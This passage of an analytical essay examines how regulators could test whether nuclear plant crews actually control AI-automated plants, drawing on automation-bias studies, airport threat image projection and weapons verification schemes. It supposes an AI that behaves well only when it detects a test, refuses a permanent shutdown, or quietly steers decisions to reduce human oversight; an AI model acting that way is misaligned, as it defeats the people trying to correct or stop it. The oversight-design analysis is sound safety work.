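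The rule was probably still a proposal at the start of December 2026. A May 2025 executive order had required the NRC to propose it by 23 February 2026 and finalize it by 23 November. The proposal came out more than two months late, after a White House review that lasted from 24 February to 21 April (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026). On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on using test data from government reactor projects, was the first major change to reactor regulations that the NRC had completed under the order. *Up & Atom*, the law firm Morgan Lewis's blog on nuclear regulation, covered a November final rule on licensing disputes but listed no final rule on microreactors.

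### With the aid or without it?

Automation can also advise operators while leaving them in charge. Suppose a plant installs an AI system that reads the instruments, names the likely fault and suggests a procedure. The plant's examiners then have to decide whether crews may use it in the exam. If they may, the result reflects how the crew and the software perform together, rather than how the crew performs alone.

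One reason to test crews with the aid is that they will have it on an ordinary shift. Another is that the aid can make their performance worse, which only a test with it would reveal. Bainbridge described a 1980 study in which operators did worse with a computer's help because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. She also expected people to respond more slowly when following advice than when working out the steps themselves.

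But she pointed out that operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice at thinking for themselves, and an exam with the aid would not reveal this loss. Say that the AI works in 98 percent of emergencies, and that the crew then copes 95 percent of the time. Without it, the crew copes 85 percent of the time. Overall, the crew handles

0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 94.8 percent

of emergencies. After some years of relying on the AI, the crew copes with only 60 percent of emergencies when it is missing. The overall figure falls to 94.3 percent, and an exam with a working aid gives the same 95 percent as before.

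A regulator that cares about the average emergency could reasonably ignore a drop of half a percentage point. But the fall from 85 to 60 percent is what matters to anyone who wants people to be able to run the plant after the AI is switched off. The average would also drop more if the AI tended to fail in the unusual emergencies where crews most need help. If it failed in one emergency in five, the same loss of skill would lower the overall figure from 93 to 88 percent.

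Neither of the Part 53 exam rules mentions decision aids, so each licensee and the NRC reviewers who approve its programme would decide whether to test operators with the AI. A licensee that followed the rules in good faith would probably do so, because its job analysis would describe operators using the AI and its simulator would include the AI to match the control room. It would test operators without the AI only if someone listed the loss of the AI as an event they must be able to handle.

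A licensee could do both, much as Casner and colleagues tested the same pilots with and without each piece of automation. The easiest way would be to remove the AI from one of the two scenarios each crew already faces in its annual test. But a weak crew could easily pass a single unaided scenario by luck. More unaided scenarios would give a firmer answer but take more simulator time.

The two results also go out of date for different reasons. A person's skill fades over months, so an unaided pass is probably still some evidence of skill by the next exam. A pass with the AI applies to the version of the software the crew used, and an update could suddenly change how well the crew and the AI perform together. A licensee that relied on aided exams would need to decide which updates were large enough to require a new exam.

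### The designers' reply

Reactor designers can argue that if people struggle with rare emergencies, the best solution is a reactor that doesn't depend on their response, rather than more practice. Dickson and colleagues write that the Part 57 criteria favour designs that can prevent or limit accidents "without active systems or operator intervention". In such a reactor, a rise in power must cause effects that push the power back down, and leftover heat must escape without pumps.

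The accident record supports them, since operators made the accidents at Three Mile Island and Robinson worse. A reactor that cools itself would be safe even if its crew had failed their exams. Bainbridge accepted part of this argument. She wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and that if designers can't provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

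She also warned that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. A plant designed not to depend on operators relies on its designers having anticipated the right accidents, and the NRC's decision to keep a manual shutdown and discretion in emergencies suggests that it doesn't fully trust them to have done so. The designers are still probably right about safety, because it would be hard to justify making a reactor more dangerous to give its operators more to do.

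But the reply covers only accidents. A reactor that cools itself passively needs neither a person nor a computer to keep it safe, so it would limit the damage a misaligned AI could do at the controls. Remote and autonomous operation is a separate change that gives software the everyday work of running the plant. A country could build passively safe reactors and still require people to operate them on site. Part 57 makes it easier to adopt both changes together, and a company that no longer needs operators for safety will have trouble justifying their wages.

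Automation would somewhat weaken human labour as a check on AI, which Timothy B. Lee's proposal for on-site workers at power plants is meant to preserve. If the crew at an operator-dependent plant walks out, the licensee has to shut the reactor down or find other licensed people, whereas an autonomous plant might keep supplying power for months. If one operator ran a whole fleet, an AI or its owner would also need to persuade, coerce or replace far fewer people.

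Even then, the plant would still depend on people to some extent. "Operator-independent" means only that the plant stays within its dose limit in an accident if nobody acts. It may still need people to repair turbines, replace sensors and bring new fuel. Those jobs could give workers more leverage over an autonomous plant than operators have. But most of these workers would not need an operator's licence, so the exams for licensed operators would not show whether anyone could still do the work without AI.

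## What does a pass prove about who is in control?

If everyone at a plant, from the reactor operators to the turbine mechanics, passed a demanding test of their job, a regulator would have good evidence that they could run the plant. The regulator would still not know whether they do run it, or whether the equipment would respond if they tried. Any policy that keeps people at power plants as a check on AI depends on knowing both, because a company's staff could pass the tests without being allowed to decide anything.

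### From the test to the plant

A regulator who concludes from a requalification exam that a crew could handle the same problems in the plant is assuming that the plant behaves like the simulator. It usually does, but the cooling valve that surprised the operators at Robinson behaved differently from the simulated one.

Even with an accurate replica, the regulator has to assume that the plant's controls respond to the crew. The simulator has a switch that blocks the depressurization system, and the switch works there because the computer model is programmed that way. In a highly automated plant, the same command might pass through software that could override it. If someone changed that software without updating the model, crews could pass every year using a switch that no longer worked in the plant. Tests of the real equipment are much better evidence than exams, but they show only that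 the equipment responded at the time. Software sophisticated enough to detect a test might respond differently on another day.

The switches could all work without anyone using them. In an exam, operators make decisions because the scenario forces them to and an evaluator is watching. Their results would be the same even if, on an ordinary day, automation set the reactor's power, scheduled the repairs and chose which alarms to display while they only watched.

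Emergency drills leave similar gaps. Staff who classify an emergency correctly show that they can apply the rules to the data they are given. In a real emergency, that data would come from the plant's instruments and computers, so software that altered the readings could determine the classification even though a shift manager still declared it. Repair teams only simulate their repairs, so a drill can't show that they could isolate a pump that the automation kept restarting. A call-in drill shows that people come when they get a message, but they might never get one if the automation controlled when messages were sent.

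Guards who win a mock attack have shown that they can keep a small armed group away from vital equipment. But an AI that already operated the pumps could take control of the plant without anyone getting past the guards. A win is better evidence of what would happen if the staff shut the plant down against the wishes of an AI or its owner. The guards could then probably stop a small group from retaking it, provided that they took the staff's side.

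### Two crews that would pass

A company could automate its plant completely but keep its licensed operators because the law requires them. It would train these operators hard, since failed exams would bring inspectors. Between simulator sessions, they would sit in the control room with their panels locked while software ran the plant. They would pass both scheduled and surprise exams, and might well score higher than a crew that runs a plant all week and has to fit its training around that work.

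At a second plant, an AI system reads the instruments and proposes each step, and nothing happens until an operator presses a button to approve it. The operators have approved every step for two years. In an exam that includes the AI, they approve its good advice and pass. They may also pass an exam without the AI, because people who defer to a machine may still have the skill to do the job themselves.

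The second plant's records would look excellent, with hundreds of human decisions a day, but they would not show whether the crew was paying attention. If the AI's advice had always been right, a careful crew would also have approved all of it. Their records would differ only when the advice was wrong. Military rules that require a human operator in an automated weapon's "kill chain" have the same weakness. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* calls this requirement too loose, partly because people tend to passively accept what an automated system proposes.

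### How often do people accept wrong advice?

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third worked alone. The rest could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 percent of the time.

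That figure overstates their deference, since some of them would have made the same tempting mistake alone. Comparing the scores is safer. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the questions right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was accurate and 31.5 percent when it was faulty. So some people must have given wrong answers to questions they could have solved without help, and an unaided exam would not have revealed this. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, although about half of its answers were wrong.

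In another set of five experiments, people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying "I don't know" (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). When nothing depended on their answers, they attempted more questions than people without AI and got fewer right. This habit would be dangerous in a control room, where an operator who admits to not understanding what the plant is doing may prompt the rest of the crew to check.

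Rewards and feedback help people reject faulty advice. In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a lottery and told them at once whether they were right. These participants rejected faulty advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for participants without these incentives. An exam with a licence at stake is more like the condition with incentives than a quiet night shift is, so a crew may look more sceptical of its AI in an exam than it normally is.

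Solving puzzles is very different from operating a reactor, but professionals have made similar mistakes in their own field. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations, and the other half a version with deliberate errors in three cases. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. If the three altered cases account for the whole difference, the doctors lost an average of about 28 points on each of them. They were free to ignore the AI, but about 70 percent consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

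*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial with 72 doctors, tested a remedy. Doctors who were shown ChatGPT's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its advice on each case scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The ratings came from three other language models, so the doctors may have caught more of ChatGPT's errors by trusting those models, which is good for patients but does little to put people in control.

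Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. Operators whose AI had been right for years would have much more reason to trust it than these radiologists had after ten mammograms.

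Other studies found much weaker effects. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 points among students. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. When the AI was wrong about an image that people could check for themselves, cadets had an estimated 8 percent chance of following its advice in the researchers' model, compared with 18 percent for civilians.

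Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, though they can't prove it. The civilians had taken part three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI. If training explains the result, that is encouraging for control rooms, because operators train far more for their work than these cadets had for identifying aircraft.

In the two studies with weaker effects, people also gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. This probably protected their judgement, and an AI that displayed its diagnosis along with the alarm would remove that protection. Adding a second operator may not restore it. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites an older flight-simulator study in which crews were as prone to this error as individuals. People in that study did better when the researchers had warned them about the error and encouraged them to verify the system's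 output.

The strength of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. None of these experiments tested reactor operators, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in control rooms. They do show that a competent person who is free to disagree can still let the machine decide.

A regulator can't judge who is in control just by counting how often a crew rejects the AI's advice. A company could make its crew look independent by telling the operators to reject one suggestion in ten. Rejections can also be mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75 percent of the time, people rejected 39 percent of its wrong advice and 28 percent of its right advice, so about two-thirds of their rejections were wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*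 (2026) concludes that a test has to measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

### What are ten passes worth?

A worked example shows how much a regulator can learn from passes. All the figures in it are invented. Suppose that a plant's crew is either in control or there for show, and that the regulator starts with even odds between the two. Bayes' rule says how a pass should change those odds:

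odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a crew in control passes ÷ chance that a crew for show passes)

If both types of crew pass 95 percent of the time, the fraction is 1, and even a hundred passes would not help show which type is in control.

A crew that is only for show might do worse, though, because people lose skills they don't use. If such crews pass only 70 percent of the time, one pass multiplies the odds of real control by 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or 1.36. That raises the probability from 50 to 58 percent. Ten independent passes multiply the odds by 1.36¹⁰, or about 21.

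| How often crews for show pass | Odds of real control after one pass | Odds after ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 1.36 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| 90 percent | 1.06 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| 95 percent | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

Odds of 21 to 1 are a probability of about 95 percent. A regulator who started out thinking that only one plant in ten had a crew in control would end up at about 70 percent. A failure is more informative than a pass, because a crew for show fails 30 percent of the time and a crew in control only 5 percent. One failure among the ten tests would reduce the odds from 21 to 1 to less than 3 to 1.

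The tests also have to be independent, which they rarely would be. Suppose half of the crews that are only for show pass 95 percent of the time and the other half pass 45 percent of the time. The average is still 70 percent, but ten passes by the same crew favour real control by only 2 to 1, because the stronger of these crews would often pass all ten tests.

The company can also raise its idle crew's pass rate above 70 percent. If it gives the crew enough simulator time to pass 95 percent of the time, the test no longer distinguishes the two types of crew. Regulators want companies to train their operators, so the company can do this without cheating, and the training also makes the idle crew safer.

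The regulator may not know whether the company has done this, and even a modest suspicion makes passes much weaker evidence. If there is one chance in five that a company with an idle crew has trained it to a 95 percent pass rate, ten passes favour real control by about 4 to 1 instead of 21 to 1. More tests barely help, because the odds can never exceed 5 to 1 however many the crew passes. A long run of passes rules out an untrained idle crew, but the regulator still can't tell a trained one from a crew that runs the plant.

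### Is it enough to be able to take over?

So far, the crew with locked panels has counted as a crew for show. If the company unlocked the panels, people could reasonably disagree about whether the crew was in control.

On what might be called the reserve view, people hold control if they could take over in time, even if automation does everything until then. A fire brigade is useful even though it spends most of its time waiting. Some cars already work this way. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares two arrangements, in one of which the automation steers until the driver turns the wheel and takes full control. On the reserve view, an idle crew with good training and working switches would be a success, and the company could rightly advertise its exam results.

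On the daily-control view, people are in control only if their decisions shape what the plant does on an ordinary day. The idle crew could intervene but doesn't, so the automation is in control until something goes wrong. The crew that approves every suggestion isn't in control either, unless its members would have rejected some suggestions.

The literature on "meaningful human control", which grew out of the debate over autonomous weapons, helps clarify this dispute. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that a person's presence is not enough, because someone in the loop may lack the information or options to affect what matters. They propose two conditions for such control. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those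 had been different. "Tracing" requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

Neither condition requires an operator to make each decision. Some writers on weapons, such as Peter Asaro, think a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree because people can control things from a distance and through machines. The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators. An automated reactor that always put safety before output, as its designers and the law intended, could therefore satisfy the tracking condition with no one in the control room.

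That may be all the control that safety requires. But it is a poor substitute for on-site workers as a check on AI, because workers can change their minds after the AI is running and refuse an order or walk out, while a designer's intentions are already fixed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a system under meaningful human control can pursue bad goals, so a plant that reliably carried out a reckless owner's wishes might qualify.

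Tracing is more useful for exposing a crew that is there for show. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 with a test driver on board. He points out that naming the driver as the responsible person would not be enough, because the driver would also need the right training and a workable way to act. A licensed operator whose control panel is locked has the training but no workable way to act.

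Responsibility can also be lost between people who each do their part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could easily happen at a plant if the AI's developers knew where it tends to fail, while the operators answered for the plant and believed that the AI rarely failed. The operators could pass every exam without anyone discovering this.

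Critics have found gaps in tracking that matter for the daily-control view. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a system can track people's immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track their more distant ones. For example, software might carry out every order that operators gave each day, yet always recommend repairs and new equipment that reduced the plant's need for operators.

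Kozlovski adds that reasons don't always favour one action. Suppose a plant could reduce power tonight to repair a pump or wait until the weekend, and good reasons support both. An AI that always made such choices would never go against anyone's reasons, but over the years it would decide a great deal. Someone who holds the daily-control view should want people to make those choices, even though the AI would choose no worse, while someone who holds the reserve view has no reason to care who makes them.

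#### Which tests matter on each view

| Evidence | If it is enough to be able to take over | If people must shape daily operation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator exam without AI | Essential | Shows only that they could decide well |
| Call-in drill | Essential if the people who would take over are off site | Of little use |
| Mock attack | Shows whether guards could hold the site during a takeover | Of little use |
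| Test of the plant's real switches | Essential | Necessary, but the switches may go unused |
| Watching ordinary shifts | Shows whether the crew would notice trouble | Essential |

The existing tests suit the reserve view much better because exams, drills and mock attacks all deal with emergencies, when a reserve has to act. The NRC came closest to testing daily control with its separate control-room observations, which it dropped in 2026. Resident inspectors still visit, but when they see an operator approve a suggestion, they can't easily tell whether the operator thought about it.

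The reserve view is the more practical of the two because it lets a company keep most of the benefits of automation and doesn't require people to make decisions that a machine would make better. As Three Mile Island and Robinson showed, more human control is not always safer. If an AI failed suddenly and obviously, a well-trained crew with working switches would probably be enough.

But someone has to decide when to take over. A reserve crew that knows the plant only through the AI's displays may not find out that anything is wrong, and the experiments on advice suggest that it might trust the AI over its own judgement. If a misaligned AI kept the power on and set off no alarms, the crew would have no obvious moment to act. People who make some of the plant's decisions every day have a better chance of noticing that the plant has stopped responding to them.

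## What would a test of human control have to include?

A test of whether people can overrule an automated plant, and whether they ever do, would need four parts. Inspectors would test whichever crew is on shift, without notice, mix some wrong advice into the automation's suggestions, have the staff give an order that the automation would not have chosen, and finally remove the automation and watch the staff manage without it. The existing nuclear tests were not designed for this purpose.

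Two of these parts have useful precedents. For years, airports have shown baggage screeners fake images of weapons. In 2015, hackers forced three Ukrainian electricity companies into manual takeover, where staff must run a function themselves after losing the automation that normally runs it.

### Choosing the crew

Inspectors would pick the date and hour at random and test whoever was in the control room, in the positions they were working. On the night of the Robinson fire, two of the operators were out of their usual positions, and a scheduled exam would probably have tested them in their usual ones.

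Surprise tests are harder to arrange because the crew can't leave a running reactor. To test them in the simulator, the company would first have to find another crew to take over, and an hour of phone calls would give everybody time to guess what is coming. Inspectors could avoid this by testing the crew in the control room, but they could then do only what is safe with the reactor running.

A company can defeat this part without a leak. If inspectors usually come on weekday mornings, it can schedule its best crew for those shifts. The guard at the gate may also call the control room while the inspectors are showing their passes. Resident inspectors would attract less attention because the crew already see them on daily rounds.

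Each visit tests only one crew. Suppose one of a plant's five crews only appears to be in control. Inspectors who picked a crew at random each quarter would have a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of missing that crew for a whole year. If they tested every crew once before starting again, they would reach it within five visits, but each crew would know it could relax after its own test. The best schedule would probably use most visits to test new crews and a few to retest crews that thought they had finished.

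### Inserting wrong advice

At a plant where an AI system suggests each step, inspectors could replace a few of its suggestions with wrong ones and record whether the crew rejects them. This is the most direct way to find out whether a crew approves everything. Inspectors have to do this before the crew knows a test has begun, because people who expect to be graded are likely to be more sceptical.

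Airports use a similar method, called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had added the item. If it had, the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed four years of results from one European airport, covering 1.2 million false images and 728 screeners. It compared the screeners' scores on these images with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests, and those who did better on the false images were more likely to find it. An increase of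 one standard deviation in the score raised the odds of finding the item by nearly half, which would take an average screener from 79 percent to roughly 85 percent.

(American screeners did far worse in covert tests. The difference may come from the equipment or the difficulty of the tests, or from the fact that the European airport was testing its own checkpoints.)

So inserted errors can help predict how people deal with real threats, but they also make people look better than they are. Scores on the false images were higher than results in the covert tests, and screeners sometimes recognise the images because they look artificial. At one international airport, screeners thought that about a third looked unrealistic. A crew could also spot planted wrong advice by an odd phrase or a slight delay. A company that wanted its crew to pass could even subtly mark the AI's genuine suggestions.

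Inspectors would also need more errors than they might expect. At the airport, a screener's score needed about 100 false images to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70 percent of the variation between screeners' scores reflected real differences and the rest was chance. A standard formula predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test:

*r*₂ = *k* *r*₁ ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*₁)

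Here *r*₁ is the original reliability, *r*₂ is the new one, and *k* is the new length divided by the old. With ten images instead of 100, *k* is 0.1 and the reliability falls to 0.07 ÷ 0.37, or 0.19. The screeners saw an average of 345 false images every six months, but an operator who received one wrong suggestion a week would need almost two years to reach 100. By the last six months, most screeners were doing so well that their scores barely differed, so it took 189 images to reach the reliability that 100 had given earlier.

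Ten inserted errors are still enough to identify a crew that approves everything. A crew that catches 30 percent of wrong suggestions would miss all ten only about 3 percent of the time. A regulator could therefore use inserted errors to find the worst crews, but not to rank the others.

Inspectors should also count the good suggestions that a crew rejects, since a crew could catch every error by refusing everything. The airport data lacked this figure because the system counted only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of them for ordinary reasons such as a large bottle of liquid.

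Inserting errors also changes the behaviour that inspectors want to measure. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, which is partly why airports use false images of threats. If a regulator inserted wrong advice for one month a year, the crew would probably be more alert in that month than in the other eleven. Inserting it all year would give a fairer result and keep the crew in practice, and the practice may well be more useful than the result.

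But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only fake images of threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it didn't add one. In a control room, the opposite mistake would be worse. An operator who has learned to treat strange advice as a test might dismiss the first sign of a real fault in the AI.

The wrong advice must also do no harm if the crew accepts it. A device could block the command the crew approved and tell them it was a test. But a saboteur could use a device that puts false advice on a control room's screens, so the regulator would have to protect it about as carefully as the reactor's controls.

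### Giving an order the automation would not choose

Next, the operators would give an order that goes against the automation, to test whether the real equipment responds to them. For example, when software is running the plant at full power because prices are high, the crew might reduce output by 5 percent and hold it there for two hours. Inspectors would check the result on their own instrument or the grid company's meter, since the plant's displays may depend on the same software.

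The test would also show who in the company has the authority to decide. A shift manager who can physically reduce power may still have to phone headquarters first. That might not matter if people at headquarters make the decision, but it would matter a great deal if they passed the question to the same AI the control room uses.

Equipment can legitimately block some orders, as interlocks do, so the company would have to list those orders before the test and explain why each is blocked. If the equipment blocked any other order, that would count against the company. A very long list would itself be a sign that the operators had little authority.

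Inspectors can try only a few orders, and only safe ones. If the software would ignore one order in 100, a test of fifty randomly chosen orders would miss the problem about 60 percent of the time. The most important order is to shut down a plant that the AI would otherwise keep running, but a company can seldom afford to give it. Planned shutdowns partly solve this problem. The reactor has to stop anyway, so the crew could stop it at an hour the software would not have chosen, at little extra cost.

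A company with locked panels could unlock them for the day of the test. Inspectors could make that harder by asking crews to give such orders every week. The company would then have to leave the panels unlocked, which is what the regulator wanted.

### Taking the automation away

In the last part, inspectors would turn off the automation for one function, such as controlling the turbine's output, and the staff would do it by hand for a set time. This part comes last because once it starts, everyone knows that a test is under way.

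Everyone involved needs to know exactly what "manual" means, because a control marked "manual" may still send commands through software that adjusts them. Partial automation can also be harder to handle than none, as it was for the pilots who steered by hand with an automatic throttle. The systems that shut the reactor down in an emergency should stay on throughout the test.

The best precedent was a real attack rather than a test. It is described in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing security information. On 23 December 2015, attackers struck three regional distribution companies in Ukraine within 30 minutes of each other. They used the companies' own control systems to disconnect substations, and about 225,000 customers lost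 power. At one company, 30 substations were disconnected for three hours.

The attackers also tried to stop the companies from recovering. They wiped computers, permanently disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, interfered with backup power supplies and, in one case, flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. The staff had no warning, and the attack was harder than any test a regulator would be likely to set, but they switched to manual operation and restored the supply within hours.

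This is encouraging evidence that people can take over from automation, but it only partly applies to a nuclear plant. The Ukrainian staff restarted a system that had already stopped, whereas a reactor's crew would have to keep the fuel cooled throughout the changeover. Distributing electricity by hand also differs from controlling a reactor. The closest nuclear equivalent would be leaving the control room and shutting the reactor down from elsewhere in the plant. After Robinson, the NRC listed control room evacuation among scenarios that are difficult to simulate, so inspectors might learn more from a live test, though a mistake would be more dangerous.

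The three companies restored the supply quickly, but two months after the attack they were all still operating under constraints. Inspectors who watched only the first few hours would have passed them without learning how long they could keep working that way. A regulator who worries about losing AI permanently should make the test last longer than one shift, to include a handover, tired staff and tasks done once a day. The 72 hours suggested in the Effective Altruism Forum post on human fallback would be long enough, though the exact number is arbitrary.

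A company could cheat by secretly giving the crew help from the supplier's engineers by phone or from another copy of the AI on a laptop. It could also train the crew intensively on one function if it knew which one the inspectors would choose. The inspectors should draw the function by lot and control communications during the test, leaving emergency lines open.

Even an honest pass shows only that the staff can run the function once told to, not that they would have decided to take over, so inspectors need the other parts of the test too. Together, the results could distinguish crews that look the same in an ordinary exam.

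| What the inspectors see | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The crew rejects wrong advice but struggles to run the function by hand | It understands the plant but lacks practice, so it could raise the alarm but might not be able to take over |
| The crew runs the function well by hand but accepts wrong advice | It has the skill but leaves the decisions to the AI |
| The crew does both well but the equipment ignores its order | It is competent but lacks authority |
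| The crew passes every part, but plant records show that it never departs from the AI's advice | It could take over, but nobody can tell whether it influences ordinary decisions |

### Danger, cost and secrecy

A live test could cause the accident that the staff are there to prevent. Inspectors should start with functions where a mistake would cost money rather than endanger people, and agree beforehand on the readings at which they will stop. They should test severe emergencies in a simulator connected to a copy of the plant's AI, where they can see whether the crew copes when that copy fails or misleads them. They should use the live plant only to test what the simulator can't reproduce.

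The planned loss of output would cost fairly little. If a 1,000-megawatt plant sells electricity at $50 a megawatt-hour (a figure chosen for the example), running it at 90 percent power for eight hours loses 800 megawatt-hours, or $40,000. But if one test in 20 accidentally shut the reactor down for two days, each shutdown would cost $2.4 million, adding an average of $120,000 to every test. Most of the expense would then come from mistakes, so a company would be right to insist on thorough simulator practice first, even though the practice would make the test less of a surprise.

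Secrecy is a harder problem because a list of functions that a crew can't run by hand would help an attacker. The regulator could publish how many plants it tested and how many failed each part, while keeping the names and details secret. Outsiders would still have to trust the regulator's judgement, as they do with the mock attacks. Trusting it is easier if the people who run the test don't depend on the company for their jobs.

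### What if the company or the AI recognises the test?

A company that recognises a test can bring in its best operators and tell them to reject something. AI systems may also behave differently when tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) suggests that a newer model may have behaved better than earlier ones partly because it was more aware that it might be under evaluation.

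In a control room, inspectors may find it easier to make overrides routine than to hide the test better. If operators override the software several times a week for normal reasons, an AI that obeys whenever it suspects a test would have to obey nearly all the time. Similarly, airport screeners know that false images appear but not in which bags, so they have to check every bag.

Testing whether an AI follows orders works much less well when the orders are rare and important. An AI could follow thousands of small instructions and refuse only when the staff tried to shut it off permanently. Inspectors could rehearse a permanent shutdown, but the AI's obedience would be weak evidence if it could tell that they intended to turn it back on.

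### Could rival states check each other?

A country might hesitate to keep people in charge of its power plants or weapons if it suspected that a rival had stopped doing so. Each country would want evidence about the other without revealing much about itself.

The most detailed relevant proposal concerns weapons. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, wanted a treaty requiring a human to choose each target and order each attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against things like incoming missiles. Their scheme for checking compliance after the fact works roughly like this:

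1. The operator gives the order at a console, which records what the operator saw, the commands, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes identifying the operator and the commander.
2. A recorder called a "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores the time and a hash of the record. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and changing even one bit of the record would produce a different code.
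3. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time of firing and receives the first box's code.
4. The state keeps the full record. Inspectors from an international organisation periodically collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack.
5. If someone has good evidence that an attack was autonomous, the organisation asks the state for the record and checks it against the code.

If a state edited the record afterwards, the codes would no longer match, which would reveal the change. The two times also help, because an order recorded after the weapon fired can't have caused the shot. At a power plant, inspectors could compare the time of an operator's command with the time on an independent sensor attached to the valve. If the valve regularly moved first, the operator's commands would not be causing it to move.

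The scheme usefully lets each state keep its secrets unless a specific attack comes under suspicion. But a hash shows only that nobody has changed the record since the recorder sealed it. If a state fed false data or staged video into the console, the hash would still match, and convincing fake video is much easier to make now than in 2013. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command.

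They also want commanders to judge targets without relying on the machine's assessment, and a video of someone's hands cannot confirm that this happened. Sealed records would therefore work better if inspectors also inserted errors, though no army will let a rival put false targets on its screens.

In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann answer some of these doubts by adding routine inspections of the places where states develop, test and keep such weapons, along with ordinary intelligence work. They think large forbidden programmes would be hard to hide, partly because powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing. That argument is much weaker for power plants, because automation already runs them openly every day. A state could leave its operators with nothing to do but watch, without running a secret test programme that its rivals might detect.

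States could instead let each other choose which plants to test, and when. The host country's own inspectors would then run the test within hours, perhaps with observers from a third country, and seal the records. Suppose a state had crews that were only for show at one in ten of its plants, and its rival chose ten plants at random. The rival would pick at least one plant with such a crew about 65 percent of the time. If the test exposed a show crew only half the time, the chance of catching one would fall to about 40 percent. That might still deter a state that expected many rounds of inspection, but not one planning a single decisive breach.

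The United States and China made statements about human control in 2026 but published no way to check them. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A week later neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

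An incident channel could help after something goes wrong, but it wouldn't reveal who was making the decisions beforehand. "Involved" is also a weak standard to verify. An officer who approves everything the AI suggests is involved in every decision, so even perfect records might show both countries keeping the agreement when machines were making the choices.

### Would it be better to examine the control system?

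These tests only sample behaviour, so no number of obeyed orders can rule out a hidden override. Software can obey its operators for years and then disobey them once. A sceptic could therefore argue that anyone who wants to know whether an AI could override the staff should inspect the code and wiring for a way it could happen.

But an examination may not rule it out either. Gubrud and Altmann thought it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find any attempt far too intrusive. They noted that switching a remotely controlled weapon to full autonomy might take only a software change, so the result of an inspection could be invalid the next day. A domestic regulator would have better access to a plant than a rival state has to a missile, but a large AI model is much harder to check than conventional software.

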